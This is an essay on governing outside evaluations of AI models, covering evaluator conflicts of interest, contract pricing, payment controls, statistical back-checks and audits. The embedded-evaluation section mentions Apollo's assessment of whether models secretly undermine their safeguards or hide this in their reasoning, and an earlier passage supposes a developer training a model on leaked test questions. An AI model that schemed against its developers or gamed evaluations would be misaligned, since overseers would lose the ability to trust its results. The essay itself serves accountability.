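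### What the rules cover

California and Illinois both passed laws on auditors' independence this year. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, to which METR's staff contributed (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). The table draws on summaries of the laws by Mondaq and in McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and on the AEF-1 clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes and criticises in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

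| | California's AB 1405 | Illinois's SB 315 | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Audits of compliance with state AI law | Yearly audits of large developers, from 2028 | Outside evaluations generally |
| Financial interests | Barred if likely to impair objectivity | None allowed except the fee | The developer may not control the evaluator; equity must be disclosed |
| Jobs | 12-month wait for people who were responsible for the audited matter at the developer | No waiting period among the criteria McDermott lists | A question about staff who simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor |
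| Disclosure | The report must describe the audit's limitations | The report names the audit staff and how the auditor manages their conflicts | The evaluator must disclose relevant potential conflicts |
| Penalty | Removal from the register, referral to the state attorney general | Fines on the developer of $1 million, then up to $3 million | None in law |

SB 315 is the clearest about fees, since it bans payment that depends on the results, as the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter proposes. AB 1405 would probably prohibit such a fee under its general standard. It is also the strictest about self-review, because it bars auditors from evaluating any of their own work. A firm that helped a developer write its safety procedures couldn't later audit them.

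AB 1405 covers only compliance audits, which leaves a large gap. An embedded evaluator who examines a model with the developer's voluntary permission may not be doing a "covered" audit, so the 12-month wait might not apply. The bill also deems licensed accounting firms in good standing to meet some of the independence requirements. Officials will have to decide what would "reasonably be expected" to impair objectivity, and they could include a donor's shares or only the auditor's own.

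Illinois law bars financial ties between auditor and developer, but it is unclear whether "auditor" means only the firm or also its staff. If it means only the firm, a staff member's $1.2 million of shares in the developer might be left to the firm's own conflict procedure. The developer publishes the audit report with redactions, and the act also exempts some information from public records requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to learn how an auditor handled a particular conflict.

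AEF-1 covers the most evaluations and is the least demanding. Bak-Coleman's main complaint is that its checklist covers only staff who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation. He says an evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was "No". That entry was accurate because the question was too narrow to include job talks. He cites METR's own process disclosures, so METR was apparently open about the talks in its report. He also cites a researcher who had recently left OpenAI and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The checklist did not show the earlier job.

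Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire keep assessing OpenAI. Nothing indicates that Anthropic has any say over Goodfire's work. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard is too relaxed about relatives and friends, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

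Most of these gaps are easy to close. Medical and scientific journals have long asked about both current and recent ties, and *PNAS*, which he cites, covers the previous 48 months. Using the same period in AEF-1's checklist would have covered the researcher from OpenAI, and the other case could have been identified by also asking about discussions of future jobs.

### When disclosure backfires

Like most conflict-of-interest policies, AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure because it takes little effort and nobody has to leave. Disclosure works only if readers adjust for what they learn and the person with the conflict doesn't become more biased. A well-known experiment found problems with both conditions.

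In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students guess the value of the coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, gave each guesser a written suggestion. The guessers earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. The researchers told only some of the guessers about this conflict of interest.

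| | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

The guessers did become more sceptical when they knew about the conflict, guessing about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 when they didn't know. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, which more than cancelled out the extra caution, and guessers earned less with disclosure than without it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because the warning made them feel entitled to.

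A minister reading an evaluation is in much the same position as the guessers in the experiment, since she can't inspect the model herself and doesn't know how far to discount a report by someone with shares in its developer. But the participants were students playing for small sums, and the advisers would never advise the same strangers again. An evaluator who exaggerates may lose their reputation, and other specialists can check some of the work.

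Later experiments show that the effect of disclosure depends on the setting. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, which improved their advice. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could also punish the adviser. Sah later found that disclosure could make advisers more careful if the setting reminded them that the client came first, as medicine does.

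*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people sometimes felt more pressure to follow advice after hearing about the adviser's conflict of interest, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private.

For AI evaluations, this suggests requiring experts to disclose conflicts early, while they can still sell the shares or decline the job, rather than at the back of a finished report. The fund should publish the conflict itself, so that the minister doesn't hear about it from the evaluator in person. It should also be able to drop the evaluator.

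### How KPMG got the inspection lists

Disclosure wouldn't have stopped what happened at KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting firms. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, inspects a sample of each large firm's audits every year. It keeps the sample secret so that firms can't tidy up the files for those audits and neglect the rest.

KPMG had been doing badly in inspections by its audit regulator, the PCAOB. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB official, who brought confidential papers with him, including a list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. One of his former colleagues passed him more information while still working for the regulator, and later joined KPMG too. KPMG received further lists from inside the PCAOB in 2016 and 2017. Its staff used the information to recheck audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in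 early 2017 after someone inside the firm reported it.

In June 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission in a settlement that also covered cheating by its auditors in training exams. KPMG admitted the facts, so this was proven misuse, unlike the ties discussed above. Criminal law may be a weak deterrent, though. In an unrelated case in 2022, a US appeals court held that a government agency's confidential plans weren't "property" under fraud law.

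A developer could train a model to pass an evaluator's unpublished test questions, so it would find them at least as useful as KPMG found the lists. A cooling-off period, a compulsory wait between two jobs, would have helped with the first leak, because the 2015 list would have been worthless after a year. According to the authorities, a KPMG partner told the new recruit that he was most valuable to the firm at that moment and would soon be less so.

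But some of the information came from people who still worked for the regulator, and a waiting period only restricts people after they leave. At most, it makes the job they hope for less tempting by delaying it. To guard against such leaks, an evaluator needs to require staff to report job talks with a developer immediately, and to end their access to that developer's tests the same day. It should also log who opens each file.

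AB 1405's 12-month wait applies to people who move from a developer to an auditor. The people in the KPMG case moved the other way, from the auditor to the company it audited, and Mondaq describes no wait for that in California. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. US accounting law already generally bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit within the previous year.

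### Declare, recuse, divest or exclude

A fund has four main remedies. It can have an expert declare a tie and carry on, recuse her from particular work, require her to divest (get rid of the interest), or exclude her altogether. It could choose between them as follows:

1. The expert writes down every tie she has now, had in the past four years or is discussing. MIT (2017) has a useful definition of equity, which includes options, warrants and other contingent interests. Its definition of family covers only a spouse or partner and dependent children, so the fund should add siblings, parents, housemates and close friends.
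2. Someone with no stake in the evaluation decides what to do. The expert can explain her position, but neither she nor her manager makes the decision.
3. If no plausible finding could noticeably change the value of the tie, she declares it and carries on. A pension fund with 1% of its money in a developer would normally pass.
4. If she can end the tie, she does so before she sees anything confidential. Selling afterwards could be insider trading.
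5. If she can't end it, the fund recuses her from evaluating that developer and, where the tie is financial, its direct competitors.
6. The fund excludes her if recusal wouldn't work, for example because she sits on a developer's board or controls the evaluator's budget, or if she hid a tie.

The biologist holds $1.2 million of shares in the developer she left 14 months ago, and she can't sell them until it goes public. Her brother works in its sales department, and last week a recruiter from a rival developer wrote to her.

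She would probably get different results under the existing rules. She would meet AB 1405's 12-month wait, but her shares would very likely make her fail its objectivity standard. In Illinois, the result might depend on whether the law applies to the firm or the individual. Under AEF-1, she could disclose the shares and continue.

Under the procedure above, she recuses herself from matters involving her old employer and its rivals, because a bad report on a competitor could raise the value of her stock. She must declare her brother's job, but it would require recusal by itself only if the evaluation dealt with his work or could decide whether he kept his job. She also has to tell the fund about the recruiter. She need do nothing more if she declines, but if she wants to talk, she must stay out of that company's evaluation until some months after the talks end.

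The biologist can still be useful despite her tie to her old employer. Bak-Coleman notes that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let panel members with a relevant tie join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. The biologist could likewise explain how her old employer filters its training data, in a written note that the evaluators can check. She wouldn't write the findings or decide which tests to run.

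Once the company is public and she is free to sell, she can divest and return. Giving the shares to her brother or to a foundation she runs wouldn't count as divesting.

### Whether strictness would leave too few experts

The strongest objection to all this is that it would exclude the people who know most. El Destape reports that METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience is presumably part of why METR can find problems in those companies' work. Barnes has argued that METR needs to hire people who might otherwise work for developers. A rule against anyone who has worked in the industry could leave evaluations to people who don't know where to look for problems.

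How serious this is depends on which ties a fund treats as disqualifying. Suppose 30 specialists can test models for dangerous biology. Twelve own shares in one of three developers. Nine others, three per developer, have a close friend or recent job at one of them. The remaining nine have no ties.

| Rule | Specialists available for each developer |
|---|---|
| Exclude everyone with any tie | 9 |
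| Exclude shareholders everywhere, others only from the developer they have a tie to | 15 |
| The same, after 10 of the 12 shareholders sell | 25 |

Judging by these invented numbers, a fund should probably put most of its effort into getting people to sell their stakes. Someone who sells early could face a large tax bill and miss a big rise in the price. The US government lets officials who have to divest postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in suitable assets, such as diversified funds. Evaluators' staff have no such right, so a fund might offer to cover part of the cost. $50,000 could be well worth paying for a specialist the fund would otherwise have to do without.

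Shares that can't be sold yet are harder to handle, and so are friendships in a field where most specialists know each other. Excluding people because of who they know would probably do more harm than good, except in the case of partners, housemates and the closest friends. A second reader from outside the field, such as a statistician or an aviation safety engineer, could check the evidence and ask why a finding became milder between drafts. They wouldn't catch every technical mistake, but they are much less likely to be looking for a job at the developer.

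The shortage of experts is a weak excuse for tolerating job talks with a developer or shares in it that an expert could easily sell. She can end those ties without giving up any of her knowledge. If she would rather keep them, the fund loses a specialist but learns something about how much the developer's success matters to her.

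## Setting the price, releasing payment and checking the work

An evaluator with no ties to the developer can still charge too much, do too little or make up results. A buyer who can't judge the science can at least question the price, write down exactly what the money is for, and have someone repeat part of the work before making the last payment.

### How each type of contract can be padded

Under a fixed-price contract, the evaluator gets an agreed sum however long the work takes. Any padding goes into the quote, and after signing the evaluator profits from every day it saves, so it has a reason to run fewer tests. This kind of contract works well for a standard set of tests that the evaluator has run many times, but badly for investigations. When METR and Redwood looked into the Hugging Face breach, they planned two days on site and needed six. A firm on a fixed fee would have worked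 the extra four days at its own expense, and might have left before the missing transcripts turned up.

An hourly contract removes that problem but lets the evaluator bill for hours nobody worked, work slowly, or charge a senior's rate for a junior's work. AI agents add another way to overbill. Mother Jones reports that METR and Redwood had so much material to read that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. They disclosed this openly, but a less honest firm could do the same and bill for weeks of expert reading. The contract should therefore list the tasks that people must do themselves and pay for the agents' work at the cost of the computing.

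A cost-plus contract repays the evaluator's costs and adds a fee. If the fee is 10% of costs, spending another $100,000 earns the evaluator another $10,000, which is why US law bars federal agencies from setting fees this way. Agencies can pay a fixed fee on top of costs, but the evaluator still has little reason to economise, and it can charge the contract for rent or computers that mostly serve other projects. It could also claim the cost of model use that a developer provided for free.

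A fund could reasonably pay a fixed price for the standard tests and an hourly rate, up to a limit, for following up unexpected results.

### Overpaying through corruption or carelessness

A high price doesn't show that anyone took a bribe. *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, 2009) estimates how much of the overpayment by Italian public bodies came from corruption and how much from incompetence. It covers purchases of standard goods, such as paper and office computers, by around 200 bodies between 2000 and 2005. For equivalent goods, a body near the expensive end of the range (the 90th percentile) paid 55% more than one near the cheap end (the 10th). If all of them had paid as little as those at the 10th percentile, spending would have fallen by 21%.

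They call waste "active" if the official gains from it, such as through a kickback, and "passive" if the official doesn't, perhaps because he has no idea what the item should cost. To tell the two apart, they used a national purchasing agency called Consip. From time to time Consip negotiated a price for some product, and any public body could then buy at that price. An official who had been overpaying out of ignorance had every reason to take the deal, while one who was profiting from the high price would stay with his usual supplier.

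Most of the bodies that overpaid behaved like the ignorant official, and the economists estimate that 83% of the waste was passive. The estimate assumes that corrupt officials avoid Consip. If some used it occasionally as cover, their waste would be counted as passive, so the true share of active waste could be somewhat higher.

This result applies only partly to AI evaluation, because two evaluations of the same model can differ far more than two boxes of paper, and no agency offers evaluations at a list price. But if waste in evaluation budgets divides in roughly the same proportions, which nobody has measured, a fund would save more by learning what the work costs than by investigating its own staff. A large pooled fund could copy the method by negotiating standard day rates for common jobs and then checking which managers never use them.

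### Checking a $1.8 million bid

An evaluator might bid $1.8 million to test a model for dangerous abilities, offering six people for 80 working days. At $2,000 per person per day, their time costs 6 × 80 × $2,000, or $960,000, which leaves $840,000 that staff time doesn't account for.

The buyer should check the day rate first. AVERI's planned budget of about $464,000 per staff member per year, including all costs, comes to roughly $2,100 a day over 220 working days, so $2,000 is a plausible all-in rate. However, METR's top advertised salary of $503,000 comes to about $2,290 a day before overhead, and a team paid at that level would legitimately cost more. The evaluator should then quote the higher rate and name the people, so the buyer can check whether they turn up.

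Then the buyer asks for a breakdown and checks each line.

| Item | In the bid | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, 480 days | $960,000 | $960,000 |
| Model use and other computing | $300,000 | $90,000 |
| Outside specialists | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Secure room and insurance | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Overhead, 25% of staff costs | $240,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$1,800,000** | **$1,350,000** |

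The computing line shrinks because the developer is giving the evaluator free use of the model, which leaves $90,000 for everything else the tests run on. The overhead line disappears because the $2,000 rate already covered rent and management, so the bid charged for them twice. Both errors could be accidental, since a small nonprofit may well have copied its overhead rate from an old grant application. If the evaluator says the extra money is for unexpected costs, the fund can keep a reserve in its own account and release it when those costs arise.

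A very low bid deserves as much suspicion. A bidder who offers to do the same job for $300,000 could pay for only 150 days at this rate, and may be planning to make up results, as Gujarat's cheapest pollution auditors probably did when they reported readings they hadn't taken.

### Paying for a full assessment and getting a narrow one

Suppose the $1.35 million contract covers three versions of the model, each with its safeguards on and off, for six set-ups in total. The developer supplies only one version, with the safeguards on, four weeks late. The evaluator tests what it has, writes an accurate report called "Safety assessment of Model X", and invoices for the full amount. Nobody has lied, but the fund has received a sixth of the testing it commissioned, and most readers of the report won't notice.

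The word "assessment" is so vague that a buyer who orders one could get any of three quite different services. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes all three under the heading of third-party assessment. In an independent evaluation, outsiders run their own tests. In a methodology review, they comment on tests that OpenAI ran. In expert probing, specialists try out the model and fill in surveys about how much it would help them or a novice. OpenAI chose a methodology review for its open-weight model gpt-oss because few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiments, in which OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible. That was a sensible reason, and the reviewers' comments led to changes, but a review of someone else's experiment produces no new measurements.

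Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time, and that this makes their work less rigorous and harder to trust. Because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, they propose common terms for describing what an evaluator was given.

A contract could list every model version, setting and question, with a price for each. The final report would mark each one as done, partly done or refused. If the developer refuses access, the fund should still pay the evaluator for the time it kept free. Otherwise the evaluator would have a financial reason to describe partial work as complete.

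Evaluators can also protect readers by stating what they didn't check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It says the report relied heavily on evidence the public can't see, including an internal survey, and that METR didn't review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

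"Embedded evaluation" can vary a lot. In the agreements announced this autumn, Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers of access, while OpenAI has negotiated separate terms with each of its four assessors.

| Agreement | Scope | Length | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | Narrow questions | None reported | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | More information than tier 1 | None reported | No approval needed. Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object in public |
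| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices | None reported | Much like tier 2, with redactions only in defined categories |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to redact evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour during one large training run | None reported | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
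| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | None reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

SecureBio's current job is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access, according to CNA. METR can look at almost everything except customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic compares this to regulators placing permanent examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is slightly generous, because bank examiners work for the government and a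 bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR has access at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is the most detailed of its four. In two stages, Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to undermine their safeguards, that strong tests can't get them to do it, that they haven't tried it during use inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. It can't do so merely because the information might look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the deal.

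The METR agreement covers much less than the broad survey METR had proposed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by thezvi, that it is "less expansive". The agreement covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, depends on the two sides agreeing on what it will cover.

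### Who pays for these assessments

It is easier to find out what the evaluators may publish than what they earn. METR takes no money from either company, so its donors pay for its work at both. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says Anthropic's evaluators must be free of the company's funding, but Anthropic pays Accenture under contract, so the rule can't be that strict.

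OpenAI's general policy, from November 2025, is to offer every outside assessor payment, in cash or in credit for using its models, though some decline. OpenAI says no payment depends on the results. Apollo normally charges the organisations it evaluates, so OpenAI is probably paying it, but the long excerpts thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement mention no fee for any of the four. thezvi thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like ordinary contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

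Six people working for four months would put in about 500 days, slightly more than in the invented bid. At $2,000 a day, Apollo's time would cost around $1 million. This figure illustrates how much expert time depends on what OpenAI lets the team see, and isn't an estimate of Apollo's fee.

### The argument over access

The companies' main reason for these limits is that they fear losing trade secrets to rivals, with stock market listings possibly ahead for both. The Indian Express reports that one idea under discussion in October was to have the company's employees watch embedded teams work. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and its position had apparently softened by 8 October. OpenAI said it wanted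 to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text of reports. Excerpts from its earlier contracts, which it published in 2025, required evaluators to get written approval before publishing.

A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. Details of how a company rewards its models during training are valuable to competitors, but an evaluator would also look at them to find the cause of bad behaviour.

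OpenAI also argues that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and says it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

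Critics weren't satisfied. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees matter because "They tell you what you're missing." thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

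By early December Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the assessors, was also complaining publicly. He wrote that OpenAI wasn't giving the access it had promised and had interpreted the entire scope as part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If that is right, 500 days of expert time meant to cover training, testing and internal use could be used on only a fraction of the training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

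Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI turned down, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would be awkward for OpenAI, but much better for the public than a confident report based on too little evidence. The dispute also shows why the contract should set out the scope line by line before anyone starts work. Because Apollo has the right to describe its limits publicly, we at least know about the disagreement in the first month rather than after the final report.

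### Controls on payment

Ordinary accounting controls can stop many of the simpler abuses, and most of them cost little.

The fund should have different people request a piece of work, approve the bill and send the money. A manager who does all three can pay a friend for work that was never done. A fund with four employees may not have enough people for this, but it can have an outside accountant release the payments.

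Before the fund pays, someone should compare the contract, the delivery and the invoice. Suppose the evaluator in the example eventually covers five of the six set-ups but bills for all six. If testing accounts for $600,000 of the price, the fund should hold back $100,000. The missing work can be hard to spot, because a report on five set-ups can look much like a report on six. The fund therefore needs a record of every test, with the time, the model version and the result. It can also ask the developer how many requests the evaluator's account sent to the model, which doesn't reveal the test questions. If the evaluator claims 40,000 test runs but the developer's servers recorded 6,000, the evaluator should have to explain the difference.

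Paying by milestone lets the fund hold money back until the work arrives. For the $1.35 million contract, the fund could pay 20% for a detailed test plan, 40% for the raw results, 20% for the report, and the last 20% after someone has rechecked a sample. A small nonprofit can't wait six months for its first payment, so the early payments shouldn't be too small.

Milestones can also accidentally make the fee depend on the findings again. If a clause releases the last $270,000 "on the client's acceptance of the report", a developer who dislikes the findings can withhold it. Payment should depend on whether the evaluator delivered what the contract lists, as judged by someone who does not work for the developer. A deadline of, say, 30 days would prevent the payer from using delay as a threat.

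Finally, the fund needs a right to inspect the evaluator's timesheets, test records and subcontractors' bills. Confidentiality clauses can prevent this. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator bound by that wording couldn't freely show a donor who was sharing the cost what it had produced or agreed to do. OpenAI's 2026 agreements may differ, but any outside payer should ask for an exception for its auditors before the evaluator signs.

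### Paid work that wasn't real

Two cases from outside AI evaluation suggest that these controls work less well against someone who produces convincing documents. The first is an allegation, and in the second the university itself acknowledged that the data were false.

Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies show that they meet security and privacy standards. In March 2026 an anonymous Substack writer using the name DeepDelver accused it of selling fake compliance. The writer said Delve gave customers evidence of board meetings and tests that had never happened, and drafted the auditors' conclusions for audit firms that simply signed them. Delve called the account misleading. It said that it only provides a platform for automating the paperwork, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also said that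 the supposedly fabricated evidence was a set of templates to help customers document what they do.

If the allegations were true, many customers could have spotted the problem easily, since a company knows whether its own board has met. But they may not have looked hard. People often buy a compliance report to show to someone else, who relies on it without having paid for it. The same is true when a developer buys an evaluation to reassure the public.

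In March 2019 Duke University agreed to pay the US government $112.5 million in a settlement. The government alleged that between 2006 and 2018 Duke had knowingly used falsified or fabricated data in applications and progress reports for 30 federal research grants. The data came from a technician in a laboratory that measured lung function in mice. The settlement didn't determine whether Duke was legally liable, but the university acknowledged that the technician had falsified or fabricated research data.

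Matching invoices to deliveries probably wouldn't have caught this, because the laboratory existed, its staff came to work, and it published papers. The problem emerged only after Duke dismissed the technician in 2013 for embezzling money and colleagues rechecked the data. A funder could have found it sooner by comparing the machines' original output with the published numbers, or by paying another laboratory to repeat some of the experiments.

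### How many results to repeat

Back-checks like those in Gujarat would do the same for an AI evaluation. A second evaluator would repeat a secret, random sample of the first evaluator's tests and compare the results.

The number of repeats needed is smaller than most people would guess. Let *f* be the share of results that are false and *n* the number of repeats. The chance that one randomly chosen result is sound is 1 − *f*, and the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *f*)^*n*. So the chance of finding at least one false result is

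1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10% of results are false, 22 repeats give a chance of 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%, and 29 repeats give about 95%.

| Share of results that are false | Repeats for a 90% chance of finding one | Repeats for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 29% (as in Gujarat) | 7 | 9 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

The total number of results hardly affects the odds of finding a false one unless the total is small, in which case the odds improve. For example, if exactly 10 of 100 results are false, repeating 22 of the 100 finds at least one false result about 93% of the time. If the invented evaluation used 300 scenarios in each of five set-ups, it produced 1,500 results. Repeating 29 of them at the original price of about $333 each would cost less than $10,000. Most of the expense would come from getting a second evaluator security clearance, a contract and a working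 copy of the tests.

The table also shows that if an evaluator falsifies only the 1% of results that would most embarrass the developer, 29 random repeats have about a 25% chance of catching it. A fund should therefore also repeat some results that it chooses deliberately, such as those that mattered most to the conclusion or that changed between drafts.

The formula also assumes that the second evaluator recognises every false result it repeats. If it recognises only 60% of them, the fund has to replace *f* with 0.6*f*. With 10% of results false, the fund would then need 49 repeats instead of 29 for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

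### When the model gives a different answer each time

A further difficulty is that AI models usually generate their answers partly at random. The same model can refuse a dangerous request on Monday and comply on Tuesday without anyone having changed it. If a repeat test disagrees with the original, the difference may be due to chance.

Suppose a model helps with a simulated cyberattack 30% of the time, and two honest evaluators each run the scenario ten times. If the first reports that the model helped three times, there is about a 30% chance that the second will report at most one or at least five. If the fund treated those gaps as signs of cheating, it would accuse many honest evaluators.

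More attempts help. If both evaluators try the scenario 200 times, their success rates should differ by more than about nine percentage points only one time in 20. But the fund is making 29 of these comparisons, and if each has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 77%, so "at least one mismatch" is no longer a useful test. The fund could count only gaps of more than about 15 points, which chance would produce roughly once in 1,000 comparisons. That would reduce the risk of any false alarm to about 3%, but an evaluator who lowered an alarming figure by 10 points would then probably go undetected.

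It therefore helps to check separately whether the evaluator ran the test and whether its result holds up. To check that the test was run, the fund can request the complete transcripts of 29 randomly chosen results and compare them with the developer's server logs. Whether a run took place doesn't depend on chance, so the simple formula works again. A person should also read the transcripts to see whether the evaluator scored them correctly, particularly if an AI agent did the scoring. Mother Jones reports that one of the researchers in the Hugging Face investigation found that such agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The fund needs new runs and statistics only to check whether the result holds up.

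Repeating an evaluation also requires the version of the model that was originally tested. Developers update their models constantly, so a result from September may be impossible to reproduce in December through no fault of the evaluator. The contract should require the developer to keep the exact version tested, along with its instructions and settings, until the back-check is over. It should also give the second evaluator the same access as the first. Under agreements like OpenAI's, where the company decides what each assessor may see of each model, nobody can repeat the work unless the developer grants them access.

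## Auditing the budget from outside and penalising misuse

Payment controls don't help much if the person running the fund agreed to an inflated bill. Someone outside the fund then has to be able to inspect the accounts, and the penalty for falsifying them has to exceed the gain. Several kinds of auditor could inspect the accounts for AI evaluation money, but much of that money is private, and auditors can see those accounts only if a contract gives them access.

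### Who can audit which money

State audit offices examine public spending. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could examine how the federal testing body uses its $10 million a year. Britain's National Audit Office could do the same for the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. But each office has to cover an entire government, and $10 million is a tiny part of government spending.

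An inspector general oversees a single department or agency and can investigate individuals for fraud. The US Commerce Department's inspector general covers NIST. American nonprofits that spend $1 million or more of federal money in a year must hire an independent accountant to check how they used it. An evaluator whose only federal money was a $600,000 grant would not need this audit.

Charity regulators check whether trustees protect a charity's money and spend it on the charity's purposes. The Charity Commission does this in England and Wales, while state attorneys general and the Internal Revenue Service share the job in the United States. These regulators can check how a nonprofit evaluator spends a donation, but they normally have no authority over a developer's payment to a consulting firm.

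A funder's auditor can inspect only what the contract allows. That may include timesheets and test logs, or nothing if the funder did not ask for access.

| Money | Who can audit it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of a government testing institute | State audit office; in the US, also an inspector general | The sums are too small to get much attention |
| Government grant to an evaluator | The same bodies, and the agency that made the grant | Small grants may get no routine audit |
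| Donation to a nonprofit evaluator | Charity regulator; the donor's auditor, if the agreement allows it | Regulators mostly react to trouble |
| Developer's payment to an evaluator | An auditor with a right of access under the contract | The developer can leave out that right or never use it |
| Free use of models | Usually nobody | No money changes hands |

The most worrying gap is in auditing the developers' payments. Accountants who audit a company's annual accounts look for errors big enough to mislead investors, and a developer with revenue in the tens of billions could waste a $10 million contract without causing one. The proposed FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report on how independent IVOs are from the industry, but that report would not be an audit of what developers pay them.

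### Digging up village roads

The effect of outside audits on theft is hard to measure because successful thieves leave few records. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) had engineers dig holes in roads to estimate how much had been stolen.

An Indonesian government programme, funded by a World Bank loan, paid villages to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical project cost about $8,900, and an elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers. Normally, the government's audit agency had about a 4% chance of inspecting a project. Olken studied 608 villages in Java in 2003 and 2004. In 283 of them, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present the results at an open village meeting.

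Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in each road and measured the layers. Surveyors collected local prices from suppliers and recent buyers, and asked workers what the project had paid. Olken used the measurements and survey answers to estimate what each road had cost, then compared that with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows away or sinks into the ground, so he also built four short test roads with known quantities of materials to see how much normally disappears.

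On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. The figure was about 28% in villages with the usual small chance of an audit and 19% where an audit was certain. Estimates of the reduction range from 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and whether extras such as culverts are included, and Olken settles on about eight. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already had an early visit did no better than those still waiting for one, so most of the reduction apparently came from the threat of an audit.

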